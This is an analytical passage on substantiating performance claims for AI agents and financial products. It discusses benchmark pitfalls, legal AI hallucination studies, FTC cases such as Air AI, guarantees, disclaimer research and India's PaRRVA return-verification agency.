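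A buyer's documents and systems can also change the result. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared working environments that two experts had built separately for the same task. Agents' pass rates differed between them by 6.6 percentage points on average, a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. The study covered only eight tasks at one company, but a seller whose agent leads a rival's by three points should not assume that it will also lead at a customer's office.

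Even when sellers use the same benchmark, they may test their models with different "scaffolds", the instructions, tools and control programs through which a model acts. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier researchers had tested four or more of the nine models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. On one web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two points.

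The score also doesn't measure how badly an agent fails. An agent that declines a task gets the same zero as one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues found cases in their logs where agents booked flights with the wrong card. An airline would care much more about that error than about a few points of accuracy.

Sellers can avoid many of these problems by testing on their customers' own tasks, but some do little testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product. Such a company would struggle to substantiate any accuracy figure.

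### Legal research tools, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers can buy AI tools that search a legal database and write an answer from the documents they find. In 2023 and 2024, sellers advertised this method as a cure for hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had bought Casetext. The Stanford-led team registered its 202 questions in advance, so it could not drop any that gave inconvenient results. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The best, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% accurately.

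LexisNexis's claim may have been true in a narrow sense, because its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer would reasonably expect "hallucination-free" to rule out that answer. LexisNexis later wrote that its promise was "not perfection," but it repeated the claim about linked citations.

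The measured rates also depend on the questions. Of the 202 questions, 22 contained a false premise and 70 concerned differences between places or changes in the law over time, which the researchers expected to be difficult. A lawyer with simpler questions might see fewer errors. Outsiders also had trouble testing the products. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to one tool and granted it only after the team had published its first results.

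LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released new products, LexisNexis's Protégé and a new CoCounsel. The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence for or against claims about the products lawyers can buy now.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* describes a later test of other products, in which three specialist tools and ChatGPT answered 200 legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

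DoNotPay made no such comparison before advertising its "robot lawyer". A seller whose product did well could now substantiate a claim that it matches lawyers on similar research questions, which few sellers could have done in 2023. The claim would not cover running a lawsuit. The test may also have favoured the AI products somewhat, because lawyers lost marks for short answers that left out expected points.

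Vendors could also withdraw before Vals AI published the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one large vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore be higher on average than the scores of all the products tested.

Courts continue to encounter invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). The count does not give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, and that number has probably risen.

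Sellers should not assume that each new model makes fewer errors. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. Nor does a high score for the underlying model show how accurate a product built on it will be. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026, with 88.56% on a set of legal reasoning tasks. A legal product built on that model adds its own database and instructions, which could make its answers better or worse.

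### When a score is a deceptive claim

The FTC has already treated one test score, Workado's 98.3%, as deceptive. It was in effect a benchmark score, since it came from a fixed set of research abstracts. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the claim. The company must now keep test records, which would help to expose leaked answers and unsuitable tasks.

The FTC would find it harder to challenge a seller that names the benchmark and reports its score correctly. "81% on SWE-bench Verified" might be acceptable in a technical report for programmers but misleading in an advertisement for shop owners. The FTC would have to show how the shop owners understood the claim. Its case would be stronger if, without telling buyers, the seller knew that the benchmark's answers had leaked or had chosen the score from 27 private attempts.

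### Rewriting "95% accurate AI agent"

Suppose a company advertises a "95% accurate AI agent" for handling refunds. The company tested version 4.2 in October 2026 on 2,000 requests, drawn at random from the previous month's records of 12 online shops. The agent had one attempt at each. It completed 1,640 correctly on its own and another 260 after an employee stepped in. It failed on the other 100, and 12 of those ended in a wrong payment.

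The 95% figure includes the 260 requests that needed an employee. Without help, the agent succeeded on 82%. A shop with 10,000 similar requests a month might expect from the slogan that its staff would have to deal with 500, when they would have to deal with about 1,800.

This help also adds to the cost. If the company charges 50 cents a request, the 2,000 requests cost $1,000. If each of the 260 interventions took four minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, they cost another $520. The total is $1,520, or 80 cents for each correct result, not counting the cost of fixing the 100 failures. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a similar way to choose an agent's set-up, by finding the cheapest level of human oversight that meets a preset reliability target.

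The evidence would support this claim:

> In October 2026, version 4.2 correctly handled 82% of 2,000 refund requests on its first attempt without human help, and another 13% with help from staff. We chose the requests at random from the September records of 12 online shops. Each correct result cost about 80 cents, including staff time but not the cost of correcting failures. Twelve requests ended in a wrong payment.

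The company would need to repeat the test if the model changed, but it may not always know about a change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name. The company should also publish the results for each shop if they vary widely, because a buyer with an unusual refund policy may learn little from the average.

Four sentences are too long for a banner, but the company could use "handles 82% of refund requests without human help" as the headline and put the rest directly below. If it kept "95% accurate" as the headline and explained the human help underneath, it would repeat the problem with Origin's exam headline.

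## Earnings claims, guarantees and warnings

Some sellers of AI agents advertise how much money the buyer will make instead of how often the agent succeeds. An earnings claim is harder to check than a benchmark score, because a buyer's income also depends on skill, the market and luck. Sellers often promise a refund to anyone who fails, and regulators often require a warning. Refunds and warnings are both meant to protect buyers who cannot judge the claim.

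### The earnings claim statement

The FTC's Business Opportunity Rule applies when a seller invites someone to start a new business, requires a payment and promises certain kinds of help, such as finding customers. The current version took effect in March 2012. The FTC sets out the rule's requirements in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) against Air AI, a company selling AI phone agents.

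An earnings claim is any spoken, written or visual statement that suggests a specific level or range of sales, income or profit. Before making one, the seller must have a reasonable basis and written evidence for it, and must show that evidence to any prospective buyer who asks. The seller must also hand over an earnings claim statement, which includes:

- the period the claim covers
- relevant characteristics of the buyers
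- the number and percentage of all buyers in that period who earned at least the stated amount

The statement accompanies a disclosure document that identifies the seller, lists its past legal actions, explains any refund policy and gives contact details for earlier buyers. Prospective buyers must receive this information at least seven days before they sign a contract or pay.

The most useful part of the disclosure is the percentage of buyers who earned the advertised amount. Suppose 200 people buy a licence to resell an AI agent, and six of them make $33,000 in a month. The seller may advertise the $33,000 but must tell buyers that 3% earned that much. A testimonial from one of the six would leave out the other 194. A seller that does not track its customers' results cannot work out the percentage, so it cannot lawfully make the claim.

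The seller still need not disclose how much the other 194 buyers lost. If the $33,000 is sales and not profit, even the six successful buyers may have lost money. The rule also does not protect a shop that buys an agent for its own use, whatever savings the seller claims. The same format would suit savings claims. A company that advertises savings of $50,000 a year could state how many of its customers saved at least that much.

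### Air AI's million-dollar licences

The FTC sued Air AI, its three owners and five related companies in August 2025, alleging that they had taken roughly $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses since at least February 2023. Their main products were an "Access Card", which cost $15,000 to $30,000 and combined business coaching with software, and a licence to resell the company's phone agent, which cost up to $100,000. According to the FTC's announcement, some customers lost as much as $250,000.

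Air AI advertised that its agent could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes and "do the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. According to the complaint, the agent often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address, and some Access Card buyers never received it. One licensee spent months building a test agent to answer questions about a construction company's floor plans. The agent read its private instructions aloud, hung up on people and made up answers to questions he had not scripted. He decided he could not show it to the client.

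The earnings claims were much larger than the prices. Salespeople told prospective licensees that a recent buyer had made $450,000 in revenue in 30 days. A marketing video said that referring one business with 12,000 AI "reps" would earn the referrer $1 million a month, and that referring a "very small client" with ten reps would earn about $10,000 a year.

Both figures come to $1,000 per rep per year. The projected million dollars a month therefore depends on finding a client willing to deploy 12,000 AI agents. At the same rate, a licensee who paid $100,000 would need ten of the small clients to recover the money in a year. The FTC believes that most licensees never resold the product.

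Under the Business Opportunity Rule, Air AI should have told buyers how many licensees had earned the amounts it advertised. The FTC alleges that it gave them neither an earnings claim statement nor a disclosure document. A proper disclosure document would have let buyers phone earlier customers. Later buyers would probably also have learned of the lawsuits that at least four private plaintiffs filed in 2024.

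The FTC applied the rule only to the licences. For the Access Card, it relied on its general ban on deception and on a rule about telephone sales, which bars false claims about a product's performance, earnings potential or refunds. Two customers could hear similar promises from the same company, but only the one buying a licence had a right to the percentage.

The FTC's case against Growth Cave also involved promises about both automation and income. The company sold software for people who wanted to run online courses, and said it would "automate nearly 100% of the process". DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) reports the FTC's allegation that users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to customers. The FTC announced a resolution in January 2026. The proposed orders would bar the defendants from misrepresenting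 that a product will use AI to increase revenue, profitability or efficiency. The FTC had used almost the same wording in three business opportunity cases the year before.

### What a guarantee proves

Air AI's contracts promised Access Card buyers a full refund if they did not take in at least double the card's price within six months. Some licence contracts offered to buy the licence back for "any other reason at all" after 120 days. Salespeople stressed these promises when a customer hesitated over the price. When one customer tried to cancel within the 72 hours his contract allowed, the company talked him out of it by pointing to the longer guarantee.

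A guarantee can be evidence of quality if the seller actually pays the refunds, because it then costs more to offer with a bad product. If 10% of buyers of a $30,000 programme fail and all of them get their money back, the guarantee costs the seller $3,000 per sale. If 90% fail, it costs $27,000, which few sellers could afford. But if 90% fail and the seller refunds only one in a hundred of those buyers, the guarantee costs $270 per sale, much less than it costs the honest seller with the better product.

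The FTC alleges that Air AI rarely paid refunds, kept customers waiting for months, and cut some off from the product after they asked for their money back. In August 2024 one of the owners emailed several of these customers that the company was "completely out of cash", but it kept selling licences. One customer worried that any refund he received would come from the next buyers' payments.

Even an honest seller can write a guarantee that covers less than it seems to. Air AI's promise for the Access Card was about revenue, not profit. A buyer who paid $30,000 for the card, spent $50,000 on advertising and took in $60,000 would have met the revenue target while losing $20,000.

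In *Selling the Outlier*, Taha (2015) describes a similar gap in guarantees from companies that sold replacement windows. Customers who saved less on energy than promised could claim the difference, but only for one year and up to a limit. Taha suggests that buyers may reasonably take a guarantee to mean that almost everyone will get the promised result. If so, a guarantee is a performance claim, and the seller needs evidence for it.

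A low number of refund requests is not good evidence of success either. R&W, the futures software company, promised customers who didn't make a profit their money back plus 10%, and only 11 of more than 1,000 buyers seem to have asked for it. If R&W paid all 11, the guarantee cost it about $30,000 on sales of more than $2.5 million. The other buyers may have been satisfied, but they may also have stopped using the program before the year was up, forgotten the offer or been too embarrassed by their trading losses to write. Air AI's customers did ask for refunds, so their complaints are better evidence about its product than the lack of requests is about R&W's.

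A buyer can learn more by checking who holds the money. If an independent party held the $30,000 until the six months ended, the seller could not spend it or delay the refund. The buyer and seller would still have to agree on what counted as success.

### Paying for each completed task

When sellers charge for each resolved query, as Intercom and Zendesk have, the customer pays nothing for a query that the contract counts as a failure and does not have to ask for a refund. This gives the seller a reason to improve the product. It is also more credible than Air AI's promise, because the seller bears the cost of each failure immediately.

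Air AI charged customers by the minute for its phone agent, so it earned as much from a ten-minute call that ended in confusion as from one that ended in a sale.

With payment per task, the price depends on what counts as a completed task. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 300 customers confirmed that the agent helped and 460 left without saying. Suppose the seller charges $1 per resolution and a quarter of the silent customers had actually given up. The agent has then helped 645 people:

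| What counts as resolved | Resolutions billed | Bill | Cost per customer helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms or leaves | 760 | $760 | $1.18 |
| Customer confirms | 300 | $300 | $0.47 |

A seller that switched to the stricter definition would have to charge $2.53 per resolution to earn the same $760. Its service would look much more expensive, although the customer's bill would be the same. Buyers who compare prices per resolution without comparing definitions may therefore choose the worse offer.

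The seller's risk is also small compared with the buyer's. If an agent wrongly refunds $200 and the seller waives its $1 fee, the shop has still lost $200. A price per task is evidence that the seller expects the agent to complete many tasks, as the seller defines them, but it is little evidence of what the agent's mistakes will cost. The contract could cover mistakes separately, for example by making the seller pay for wrong refunds up to a stated amount.

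### Warnings about past returns

US mutual funds that advertise their returns must warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) asked 167 people recruited online to imagine investing $1,000 in one of two funds. The funds had the same average return, but one had risen steadily and the other had no pattern. Participants saw 4, 7 or 11 quarters of results, and half of them also saw the warning.

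People preferred that fund more when its run of rising returns was longer. Their average preference on a nine-point scale rose from 5.6 with four quarters of rising returns to 7.0 with 11. The warning made no measurable difference, although 81% of those who saw it recognised it afterwards. Participants mostly took it to mean that past performance was a "helpful but uncertain" guide. They agreed with the warning but did not think it was a reason to ignore the returns.

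In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers tried a blunter warning, which said that according to scientific research, funds "cannot perform any better than luck", so their past performance was irrelevant. This made people less willing to buy, though the differences between the warnings only just reached statistical significance. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement did not help.

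An earlier study, *Worthless Warnings* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010), reached a similar conclusion. It also compared the standard warning with a more specific one, which said that funds that had beaten their peers generally did not do so again. According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010), the specific warning worked better but did not completely dissuade the students in the test. The researchers conceded that they had probably overstated the effect of warnings, because people read advertisements more carefully in an experiment than when leafing through a magazine.

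Warnings can also lead people to make worse choices. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton tested whether people would choose a fund with low fees over one with good past returns. The standard warning helped neither 400 experienced investors nor 596 people who had never invested, and it pushed people with little financial knowledge towards the more expensive fund. A different message, which highlighted the benefits of low fees, did help the people who had never invested. It gave them a better way to choose, while the standard warning only casts doubt on relying on past returns.

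Green and Armstrong reviewed 18 experiments on warnings that governments require in advertisements. The warnings increased confusion in all 18 and were useless or harmful in the 15 that measured attitudes or decisions. This is strong evidence against assuming that a warning works, but the experiments with blunter wording suggest that its effect depends on its content.

A blunt warning that past results are irrelevant is hard to transfer from funds to AI agents. A regulator can fairly say this about a fund, because its past returns are nearly useless for predicting its future ones. The same warning would be false for a busy customer-service agent, since last month's results are good evidence about next month's if neither the model nor the work changes. The warning suits a stock-picking model with a six-month record much better.

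### Telling readers how much the seller left out

A more promising remedy is to give readers the information they need to judge the selection. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that companies advertise their best funds. The advertised funds' median rank was between the 79th and 100th percentile, depending on the comparison. The researchers then tested how readers respond, in experiments that Taha describes in detail.

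Participants in one experiment saw an advertisement for two funds that had beaten the S&P 500 by several percentage points a year. Some learned that the company ran only those two funds, and others were not told how many it ran. Both groups formed the same opinion of the company and were equally willing to invest in its next fund. Both financial professionals and novices failed to consider that the company might have advertised only its best funds.

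In another experiment, the advertisement showed two growth funds from Fidelity, a large investment company. Reminding participants that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds lowered their expectations for the company's other funds and their willingness to invest. The reminder worked even though all but one participant already thought that Fidelity probably chose above-average funds to advertise.

People may know that sellers present their best results and still fail to adjust for this until they see how many attempts those results were chosen from. This supports asking sellers to disclose how many strategies they backtested or model versions they tried.

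### "Results not typical"

Testimonials create the same problem, because a seller picks the customers who did best. For many years advertisers could use an exceptional customer's story if they added that the results were not typical. The FTC commissioned research on whether readers heeded this disclaimer.

Hastak and Mazis (2003), in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, showed 200 users of dietary supplements a letter promoting one. All but one group also received a booklet of 18 testimonials, either with no warning or with one of four warnings in a box on every page. The print was larger and bolder than advertisers normally use. The table gives the share of each group who thought that the supplement would help at least about half of the people who tried it:

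| What people saw | Breathing | Energy | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 12% | 29% | 12% |
| Testimonials, no warning | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| Long disclaimer | 76% | 97% | 82% |
| Short disclaimer | 71% | 82% | 76% |
| "You are not likely to have similar results" | 74% | 86% | 71% |
| "These testimonials do not prove our product works" | 71% | 74% | 68% |

None of the warnings significantly reduced these beliefs. When the researchers asked what the booklet had communicated, only one of the 132 people who had seen a warning mentioned it. With about 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a reduction of ten percentage points. But beliefs about energy were higher with each warning than with no warning, so the study probably did not miss a large benefit.

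A second FTC study, which Taha summarises, included an advertisement for a business opportunity with testimonials that mentioned monthly incomes of $2,200 to $2,600. Of the people who saw it, 64% thought it meant that newcomers could expect at least $2,200, and 39% themselves believed that newcomers could expect at least $2,000. Many readers doubted the claim, but a seller needs to persuade only some of them. Air AI's licensees read testimonials with much larger figures.

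In 2009 the FTC changed its Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies the law to testimonials. A disclaimer that results are not typical is no longer enough in most cases. If a seller cannot show that a customer's experience is representative, it should clearly disclose the results that buyers can generally expect, and it needs evidence for those results. The FTC said it was sceptical that a disclaimer alone could work, but did not rule it out. It also accepts that people understand some results to be exceptional, such as a jackpot at a casino.

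This makes the usual customer success story harder for a seller of AI agents to write. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of one retailer's queries but 55% of a typical customer's. An advertisement about the retailer should also include the 55% figure, so the seller has to have measured it.

Taha doubts that even this is enough, because people's estimates stay close to a striking figure even after they learn that it is unrepresentative. Taha wants regulators to consider banning advertisements of atypical results, and has asked why advertising fund returns should be permitted "in the first place" if a good disclosure is one that makes people disregard the data.

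The argument is strong for weight-loss products and for funds that did well by luck, because a buyer learns almost nothing from the best result. It is weaker for business software. A bank choosing an agent may learn more from one other bank's results, even unusual ones, than from the average of 5,000 shops. Requiring sellers to show the typical figure next to a customer's story would still let buyers see such results.

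The FTC has sometimes set a stricter standard. In its 2012 settlements with the window companies, it required evidence that "all or almost all" customers would achieve any advertised saving. Taha points out that this would rule out even a typical customer's story, since about half of customers do worse than a typical one. The standard makes more sense for companies that guarantee a result.

### Warnings that sellers buried or rewrote

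Those experiments tested warnings that people could easily see. Gregory Gramalegui, who sold access to an online futures trading room for about $300 a month and a full package for nearly $7,000, made his much less visible. In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Gramalegui* (2018), Judge Robert Blackburn found that he had placed his risk warnings in seven-point type at the foot of each web page, in a scroll box that showed only the first four lines. He also had the warning in his emails shortened after complaining that it took up a third of the message.

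Gramalegui claimed that he was "winning every day" and that his system was 90% or 95% accurate. His own trading accounts had net losses in 36 of the 60 months ending in February 2015, and he earned $538 in his best month. He twice advertised a "huge winner" from the previous day when he had made $8.50. He kept no record of his customers' results. One customer, a machinist who hoped to replace his salary, lost more than $6,000.

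The CFTC had already ordered Gramalegui in 2001 to stop misrepresenting results and to print the required warnings. When the agency asked for a copy of his website in 2014, he removed the scroll box and strengthened the text before handing it over. He did not know that investigators had saved the original a week earlier. Blackburn held that the warnings would not have excused him anyway, because a general statement about risk does not automatically protect a seller "where the overall message is clearly and objectively misleading".

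Trendy Systems sold signals for futures trading online. Its website advertised simulated returns of 300% and 600% a year, while its owners lost money overall trading the same systems. Trendy replaced the warning that Rule 4.41 prescribes with its own, which said that "past real or hypothetical performance" was no guarantee. This wording implied that some of the results were real, but all were simulated. The CFTC settled the case in May 2000 for a $10,000 penalty, and the respondents neither admitted nor denied the findings.

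Trendy's main problem was that it promoted simulated profits while hiding much worse results from real trading over the same period. The CFTC considered this fraud, and correct wording would not have fixed it. A company does something very similar when it advertises an AI agent's benchmark score while its customers' logs record much lower success.

### Notices that an AI "can make mistakes"

The word "AI" can itself raise expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse and no AI. The researchers told the students in one condition that they would have no support, in another that AI was predicting their movements, and in a third that AI was also reading signals from their bodies.

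Before each round, participants rated how well they expected to do compared with the other set-ups. The average was 3.6 out of 7 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each of the supposed AI versions. Participants' speed and error rates did not differ significantly between set-ups. The rating question prompted them to expect a difference, and 28 students are too few to exclude a small effect on performance. Still, nobody suspected the deception, and some said afterwards that the predictive version felt smoother or faster. Trying a product may therefore fail to correct an inflated expectation, which is another reason not to rely on trial periods and refunds.

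Many AI products carry a short notice that the AI can make mistakes. None of these experiments tested that notice. Most studied decisions to buy, whereas a notice beside a chatbot's answer may also remind people to check it. But the notice has the features that made the fund warning weak. It is the same for good and bad products, appears whether or not the answer is risky, and tells users something they already believe. Users can reasonably conclude from it that the AI is usually right, just as investors concluded that past returns were a helpful guide.

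A notice that an agent "can make mistakes" is also a poor defence for a seller that makes a specific claim elsewhere. It does not correct a claim of "95% accurate" if the real figure is 82%, because an agent that is right 95% of the time also makes mistakes.

A useful notice would tell users how often the product fails and at what. The maker of a legal research tool that gave false or unsupported answers to 17% of test questions could write, "About one in six answers in our tests contained an error or a citation that did not support it. Open every case before you rely on it." In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, buyers avoided many bad AI systems once they saw accuracy scores, which suggests that people can use such numbers. The figure's reliability would still depend on the seller's test.

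## Independent verification of track records

When a legal research company publishes its own error rate, buyers still have to trust the company's test. Having someone other than the seller verify the record could reduce the need for that trust. Finance has tried this in several forms. An outsider scored newsletters without asking their publishers' permission, and investment firms hire their own checkers. Since May 2026, an agency in India has also collected sellers' recommendations before their results are known.

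### Scoring newsletters without their consent

In 1980 Mark Hulbert started the Hulbert Financial Digest, which ranked investment newsletters. He subscribed to them, built model portfolios that followed their advice, and sold the rankings to investors. The newsletters could not remove a bad year from his records, which eventually covered enough newsletters for economists to study the whole industry.

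*Market timing ability and volatility implied in investment newsletters' asset allocation recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1996) examined 237 newsletter strategies from 1980 to 1992. The sample contained 15,172 recommendations, according to CXO Advisory, a website that summarises investment research. Each strategy recommended a mix of shares and cash. The newsletters did not systematically recommend more shares before the market rose or fewer before it fell, as a skilled strategy would have done.

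A strategy that keeps half its money in cash will usually earn less than the market but also take less risk. To account for this, Graham and Harvey's 1994 working paper compared each of 237 newsletters with a buy-and-hold portfolio whose returns had the same variance. Only a few newsletters seemed to earn more than their match, and some would have done so without any skill. If every newsletter had a one-in-20 chance of passing a statistical test by luck, about 12 would pass.

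*Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (Andrew Metrick, 1999) used the same archive and reached a similar conclusion about stock-picking. The 153 newsletters it studied showed no significant skill overall, and those that had recently done well did not later outperform the rest. The evidence on market timing is slightly more favorable to recent winners. *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (Graham and Harvey, 1997) examined 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995 and also found no special information in the group as a whole, but suggested that letters on a "hot streak" might be worth attention.

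An independent verifier can also count costs that sellers would prefer to ignore. CXO Advisory's *Classic Paper*, which covers a study by Jeffrey Jaffe and James Mahoney, notes that investment newsletters generally encouraged much more trading than mutual funds did. A track record that excluded commissions would therefore have overstated what subscribers earned.

A rating service funded by its readers gives sellers no control over their scores, but it is hard to finance because readers can share its rankings with people who have not paid. Mark Hulbert closed the Hulbert Financial Digest, which ranked investment newsletters, in 2016 and later ran a service that charges newsletters a flat fee to audit them. A newsletter that expects a poor score can now decline to sign up.

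Independent testers would also find many AI products harder to score than newsletters. Anyone could buy a newsletter, but a customer-service agent works inside a company's systems. Sellers can also refuse to give testers access, as Thomson Reuters did with one of its legal tools.

### What GIPS verification covers

Investment firms that follow the GIPS standards can hire an independent verifier to examine whether they have designed suitable policies for building composites and for calculating, presenting and distributing results, and applied them across the whole firm. This addresses selective reporting, since a firm that applies sound policies cannot drop its worst accounts from a composite.

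Verified firms must disclose that verification "does not provide assurance on the accuracy of any specific performance report". A firm that wants a closer check can pay for a separate "performance examination" of a single composite.

The difference matters because verifiers work from samples. Suppose a firm has 40 composites, one with a serious error, and the verifier picks five at random to test in detail. It will miss the faulty one 87.5% of the time. The firm's policies may still be sound, and the verifier's report would be correct, but a client who bought the faulty composite's strategy would have relied on a wrong number.

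The firm also decides whether to be verified at all, chooses the verifier and pays it. A verifier known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Concern for its reputation gives a verifier some reason to be careful, but only if buyers know which verifiers are strict, and most retail investors have probably never heard of any of them.

### Hedge funds that revised their past returns

A verifier who checks a track record at the end of the year may see a different record from the one that earlier buyers saw. Hedge funds voluntarily report their monthly returns to commercial databases, which investors use to choose funds. *Change You Can Believe In?* (2015), by Andrew Patton, Tarun Ramadorai and Michael Streatfield, compared copies of these databases saved at different dates between 2007 and 2011.

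About 40% of the more than 18,000 funds had changed at least one past return by 0.01 percentage points or more, and over 20% had changed a monthly return by at least 0.5 percentage points. Downward revisions were larger and more common than upward ones. Funds that had revised their histories later performed worse than funds that had not.

Even a downward revision, which makes the final record less flattering, can hide an earlier overstatement that investors relied on. Suppose a fund reports a 3% gain in March, attracts new investors in April and corrects the gain to 1% in June. Anyone who audits the database in July will find the right figure, although the April investors relied on the wrong one. Some revisions are honest, because hedge funds own assets that are difficult to value. A good log would accept corrections but keep the original entry and the date of each change, so that buyers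 could see how often a seller's first figures were too high.

### India's verification agency

India is stricter. Its regulator, SEBI, used to bar investment advisers and research analysts from advertising past performance. Brokers that offered algorithmic trading, in which programs place the orders, could not refer to an algorithm's past or expected returns, or associate with a platform that did.

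SEBI's *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (2025) opened an exception in April 2025. All these sellers may now advertise past results if a recognised agency has verified them. The agency must be an established credit rating agency, and it works with a stock exchange that processes the data. The rating agency remains fully responsible for the result. Verification works as follows:

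1. The adviser or analyst sends each recommendation to the exchange, either when clients receive it or at the end of the day, depending on the type of recommendation.
2. The exchange combines the recommendations with market data, which it gets from exchanges, clearing corporations and other institutions.
3. It calculates returns and risks by a method that the rating agency has to publish.
4. The agency puts the results on its website, and every advertisement that uses them must link to a summary there.

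CARE Ratings, the company that became the verification agency, puts the number of risk and return measures at close to 50 in *SEBI Chairman Shri Tuhin Kanta Pandey inaugurates PaRRVA pilot launch* (2025). That would give a seller many to choose from, but SEBI bans selective presentation and arbitrary choices of dates.

The most original rule requires a seller that advertises one verified portfolio or algorithm to state how many it had verified during the period and the range of their results. For example, a broker with 20 verified algorithms may advertise the best one's 35% gain, but must add that it was one of 20 and that results ranged from −18% to 35%. In the experiment with Fidelity's growth funds, reminding people how many funds the company ran was enough to lower their expectations.

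The range could still mislead, because it depends on only two of the 20 algorithms. The advertisement would be the same whether the other 18 all gained 30% or all lost 10%. Adding the median would solve this with little extra work.

A seller that recommends single shares must give the number and range of all its picks and may not name any of them. This rule would have barred AltIndex from mentioning Nebius's 383% rise. Sellers also may not advertise an individual client's returns, which rules out the success stories that worked so well in the testimonial experiments.

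Verification is weakest at the first step, recording what the adviser recommended and when. An exchange records a share's price at noon, but not what an adviser told clients at noon. If the adviser may report at the end of the day, it could leave out picks that have already fallen. Suppose it recommends ten shares in the morning, and by the close five have risen by 1% and five have fallen by 1%. The average gain is zero, but if the adviser reports only the five that rose, its track record starts with a 1% gain. For trades that open and close on the same day, the adviser would know every result before reporting.

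The disclaimers SEBI requires state that verification relies on data from the sellers. The agency could catch omissions by subscribing to the service, as Hulbert did, but anonymously rather than openly, and comparing the advice it receives with what the adviser reports.

### Old records under the new system

The agency checks only results from after a seller enrols. Advisers' associations asked for some way to use earlier results, and SEBI's *Ease of doing business* (2025) set out a temporary compromise. An adviser may show earlier results that a professional accountant has certified, but only one-to-one with a client who specifically asks. The adviser may not put them on its website.

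The Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA) began regular service on 4 May 2026, after a pilot that started in December 2025. SEBI (2026) announced that the service would cover investment advice, research and algorithmic trading. SEBI's *Operationalisation of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (“PaRRVA”)* (2026) gave advisers until 3 August to enrol if they wanted to keep using their certified older results. SEBI's *Extension of timeline for enrolment with PaRRVA* (2026) moved the deadline to 3 September in response to requests from the industry and the agency. Even advisers that enrolled in time must stop using the older results after 3 May 2028.

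By then, the longest verified record will cover two years, which is usually too short to distinguish skill from luck. An adviser with an honest ten-year record will have lost its best evidence. SEBI could have let advisers keep using such records with a clear label, but sellers choose which old records to have certified, and an accountant who checks the arithmetic may never learn about the others.

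### Few sellers have joined

On 12 October 2026, Business Standard's *Sebi nudges brokerage firms to join return verification platform* (2026) put enrolment in the platform at around 360. This included more than 250 of India's roughly 2,270 registered research analysts and around 110 of its 1,048 investment advisers, or about 11% of the two groups combined. Only four of the large brokers that SEBI calls "qualified stock brokers" had joined (Groww, HDFC Securities, Angel One and SMC Global). No algorithm providers had enrolled.

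Even the 11% may overstate interest in verified results, since some firms may have enrolled mainly to keep using their old results until 2028. New members also have to send their recommendations through the platform for 90 days before they can use the verified results, so a firm that enrolled on the September deadline would have had to wait until December.

The industry complains mainly about the price. A large broker that offers advice or research can pay a flat 10 million rupees a year (roughly $110,000 at late-2025 exchange rates), or an eighth as much, 1.25 million rupees, for one recommendation in each of five categories, such as single shares and derivatives. Trading members pay four million rupees a year or 500,000 per recommendation, and those with fewer clients pay less.

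One industry participant told Business Standard that the platform was great except for its cost. Pankaj Prasade, who runs the service at CARE Ratings, called enrolment "robust". That overstates an enrolment rate of 11%, although sellers that never advertise their returns have no reason to join, and nobody has published how many sellers advertise them.

Cost may not be the only obstacle. A seller that expects mediocre results has good reason to stay out, because the agency publishes verified results on its own website whether or not the seller likes them. Clients could reasonably be suspicious of a missing record if nearly every adviser took part, but with participation at 11%, they can infer almost nothing from it.

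The system has no algorithm providers, which is especially unfortunate for anyone who wants to copy it for AI trading agents. The rule that best fits these agents is the duty to disclose the number and range of all verified algorithms, and no provider has had to follow it so far.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

CARE Ratings earns its fees from the sellers it verifies. In its *Q4 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), an executive described registered advisers, research analysts and algorithm providers as clients of its verification service. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly such an arrangement can fail and how to improve it.

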